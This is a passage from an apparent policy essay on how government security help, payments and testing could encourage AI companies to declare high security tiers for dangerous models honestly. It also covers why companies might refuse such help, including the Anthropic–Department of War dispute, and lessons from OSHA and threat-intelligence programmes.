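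The help could make a difference in the European Union, where the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. At the same chance of detection, that fine makes honesty the less expensive choice for a company without help if its turnover is at least $50 billion. If the government covers the $150 million, that threshold falls to $35 billion. So in this example, the help changes the decision only for companies with turnover between $35 billion and $50 billion, and only if the EU imposes the maximum fine.

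#### Help for everyone, or only for high tiers?

Government help that is equally useful in every tier gives a company no extra reason to declare a high one. For example, if free intelligence is worth $100 million to a company in any tier, it may make the weights safer, but it doesn't change the company's incentive to declare a high tier.

But a government can offer every company help that is useful mainly to those with high-tier models. Suppose it publishes a tested design for a secure data centre that cuts the cost of high-tier security from $150 million to $50 million. Any company may use the design, but only one that needs the extra security saves the $100 million. Declaring the high tier now costs $400 million, and a company with a safe model doesn't profit by exaggerating because it would still have to pay that amount.

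A government could also offer $100 million only after a company declares the high tier. The honest company would save the same amount, but it would have to wait for a decision. If a product line earns $10 billion a year, a three-month delay costs about $250 million, more than the company's entire security bill, even if it eventually makes every sale and loses only interest at 10% a year. A company could reasonably turn down free background checks if it had to wait three months for them before launching.

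Conditional help therefore has to be ready before anyone knows which models will need it. Nevo suggests that small secure sites could house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovers only after training that it needs strong protection. If such a site were already running, a company could declare a high tier and move the model there within days or weeks. It would also have less reason to persuade itself that the model wasn't dangerous.

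#### When help rewards exaggeration

If government help were worth more to a company than a high tier costs, the company would gain by declaring that tier for a harmless model. The government would then pay to protect models that don't need it, and no one could use the tier to identify dangerous models.

Smaller payments can have the same effect, because the cost of a high tier varies by model. Suppose the payment is $300 million. For a research model that a company never planned to sell, the tier might cost only $100 million, so the company would gain $200 million by exaggerating the model's danger. For a product about to launch, the tier might cost $1 billion, so honesty would still cost the company $700 million. The payment would encourage the company with the harmless research model to exaggerate, but it would not persuade the company with the dangerous product to be honest.

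The government could instead pay a share of the company's actual security costs. If it paid 80% of a $150 million bill, the company would still have to pay $30 million and bear any lost sales. The company would be much less tempted to exaggerate, but some temptation would remain because better security also protects its own secrets from rivals, and it might gladly pay $30 million for $150 million worth of protection. The government would also have to check the bills, since a company could count ordinary computing costs as security.

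As another safeguard, the government could test a model before helping the company secure it. The government would then depend less on the company's honesty, but testing requires expertise that is in short supply. It could save staff time by testing only a random sample of models and recovering the money it spent on help from companies found to have exaggerated their models' capabilities.

A government could also reward a company for testing, whatever the result. In the earlier example without penalties, a company needed about $533 million for each high tier it declared to make testing and telling the truth worthwhile, but that amount also made exaggeration profitable. If the government instead paid $160 million, the average cost of testing and telling the truth, for each model's complete test records, the company would gain nothing by exaggerating.

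If every company were honest, both schemes would cost the government the same on average, because 30% of $533 million is $160 million. Paying for records avoids rewarding exaggeration, but it doesn't stop a company from running weak tests or hiding a bad result. The government would need to set a minimum effort for the tests and punish companies that falsified their records.

### Why might a company refuse?

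An AI company that lets a government attack team into its network exposes its weights, research methods and security weaknesses to that team. Mitch and colleagues think companies may fear that what the team finds will lead to more government scrutiny. They suggest starting with exercises in which the attackers and the company's own security staff work together openly, after agreeing on what the team may test and who may see the results.

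The government can also lose the secrets it collects. Ladish gives the example of the US personnel office, where Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records, including many security clearance forms, which cover applicants' debts, relationships and foreign contacts. A company that sent its researchers through the same process would create a file on each of them that a foreign spy could use for blackmail.

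#### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's experience shows that the government can be an adversary as well as a helper. Chatham House reports that Anthropic became the first American company to be labelled a supply chain risk, after a dispute with the Department of War (the Pentagon) over military uses of its models. On 5 June, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts saw this as a response to the dispute. The two sides were still in court in July.

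The conflict was over military use, so it doesn't prove that the government would punish a company for declaring a high tier. Anthropic's reported work with the NSA suggests that one part of the government can cooperate with a company while another fights it. But that split also means that even if the NSA promised to use a security test only to improve Anthropic's defences, it couldn't promise that the Department of War would leave the company alone.

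The existing programmes add to the problem. The NSA offers its free security services to defence contractors, so a company that the Department of War excludes from its contracts could lose access to them. If help depends on accepting military uses, a company that wants it must give up a policy that its staff and customers may care about. Ladish thinks SL5 is impossible without the government but worries about giving the government exclusive control of such a powerful technology.

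#### Foreign customers and staff

Some proposals would combine help with secrecy. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants the government to share the cost of protecting the most dangerous models, and calls this spending a "strategic co-investment". He would also treat those models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and require clearances for the people who work on them. A company could then find it very hard to sell such a model abroad or let its foreign researchers work on it.

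That could cost far more than the help is worth. Suppose foreign customers provide 40% of the revenue from a $10 billion product line. If declaring a high tier brings a 10% chance of losing them for a year, the expected loss is $400 million, which outweighs help worth $300 million. The risk of a temporary suspension matters less. An 18-day suspension like Fable 5's would cost the product line about $490 million in revenue, so the chance of one would have to rise by about 61 percentage points to cancel out the same help.

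#### Does disclosure always bring restrictions?

Companies have also told the government about dangers without losing access to their markets. In December 2026, the NSA urged agencies to upgrade their encryption after AI companies made discoveries that could weaken it, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies publicly supported the move. These discoveries may have been easier to disclose than what Mythos could do, because the remedy was for other organisations to update their systems. The most obvious remedy after Anthropic's Mythos announcement was to restrict the company's own product.

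### Evidence from other assistance programmes

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, funds a service that offers help largely without punishment. A small or medium-sized business can ask for a free, confidential visit from a safety consultant. The consultant doesn't issue fines and normally doesn't pass the findings to OSHA's inspectors. The employer must agree to fix any serious hazards, and the consultant can refer the case to the inspectors if it doesn't. Businesses with very good safety programmes can also earn a temporary exemption from routine inspections.

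A version for AI companies might send security experts who report only to the company, unless the company refuses to fix a serious weakness. This would address the fear that asking for help leads to restrictions. It would be less useful for determining a model's tier, because experts may need weeks of testing to find a dangerous ability, whereas a safety consultant can see an unguarded machine.

It's hard to tell from the OSHA service whether free help makes companies more honest. Employers who invite a consultant in may already be more willing than others to admit and fix problems. A fair test would offer the service to a random group of employers, then compare how accurately that group and other employers reported hazards or injuries.

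Companies don't always want the help governments offer. In a 2019 survey of organisations that used cyber threat intelligence, only 15% to 18% of respondents named a government sharing programme as their main source, and 17% named an industry sharing group. Mitch and colleagues cite other government platforms that industry barely used. An industry expert told them that officials share too much technical data that companies can get elsewhere, and too little about which states are targeting companies and why. AI companies are more likely to value help they can't buy, such as checks against intelligence databases.

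Experience in the defence industry suggests that government help doesn't remove the need for checks. The NSA offers contractors free threat intelligence and attack testing, yet the Pentagon decided to require outside assessments for many of them. This fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies were more likely to confess environmental violations after a recent inspection, and not only when they had immunity.
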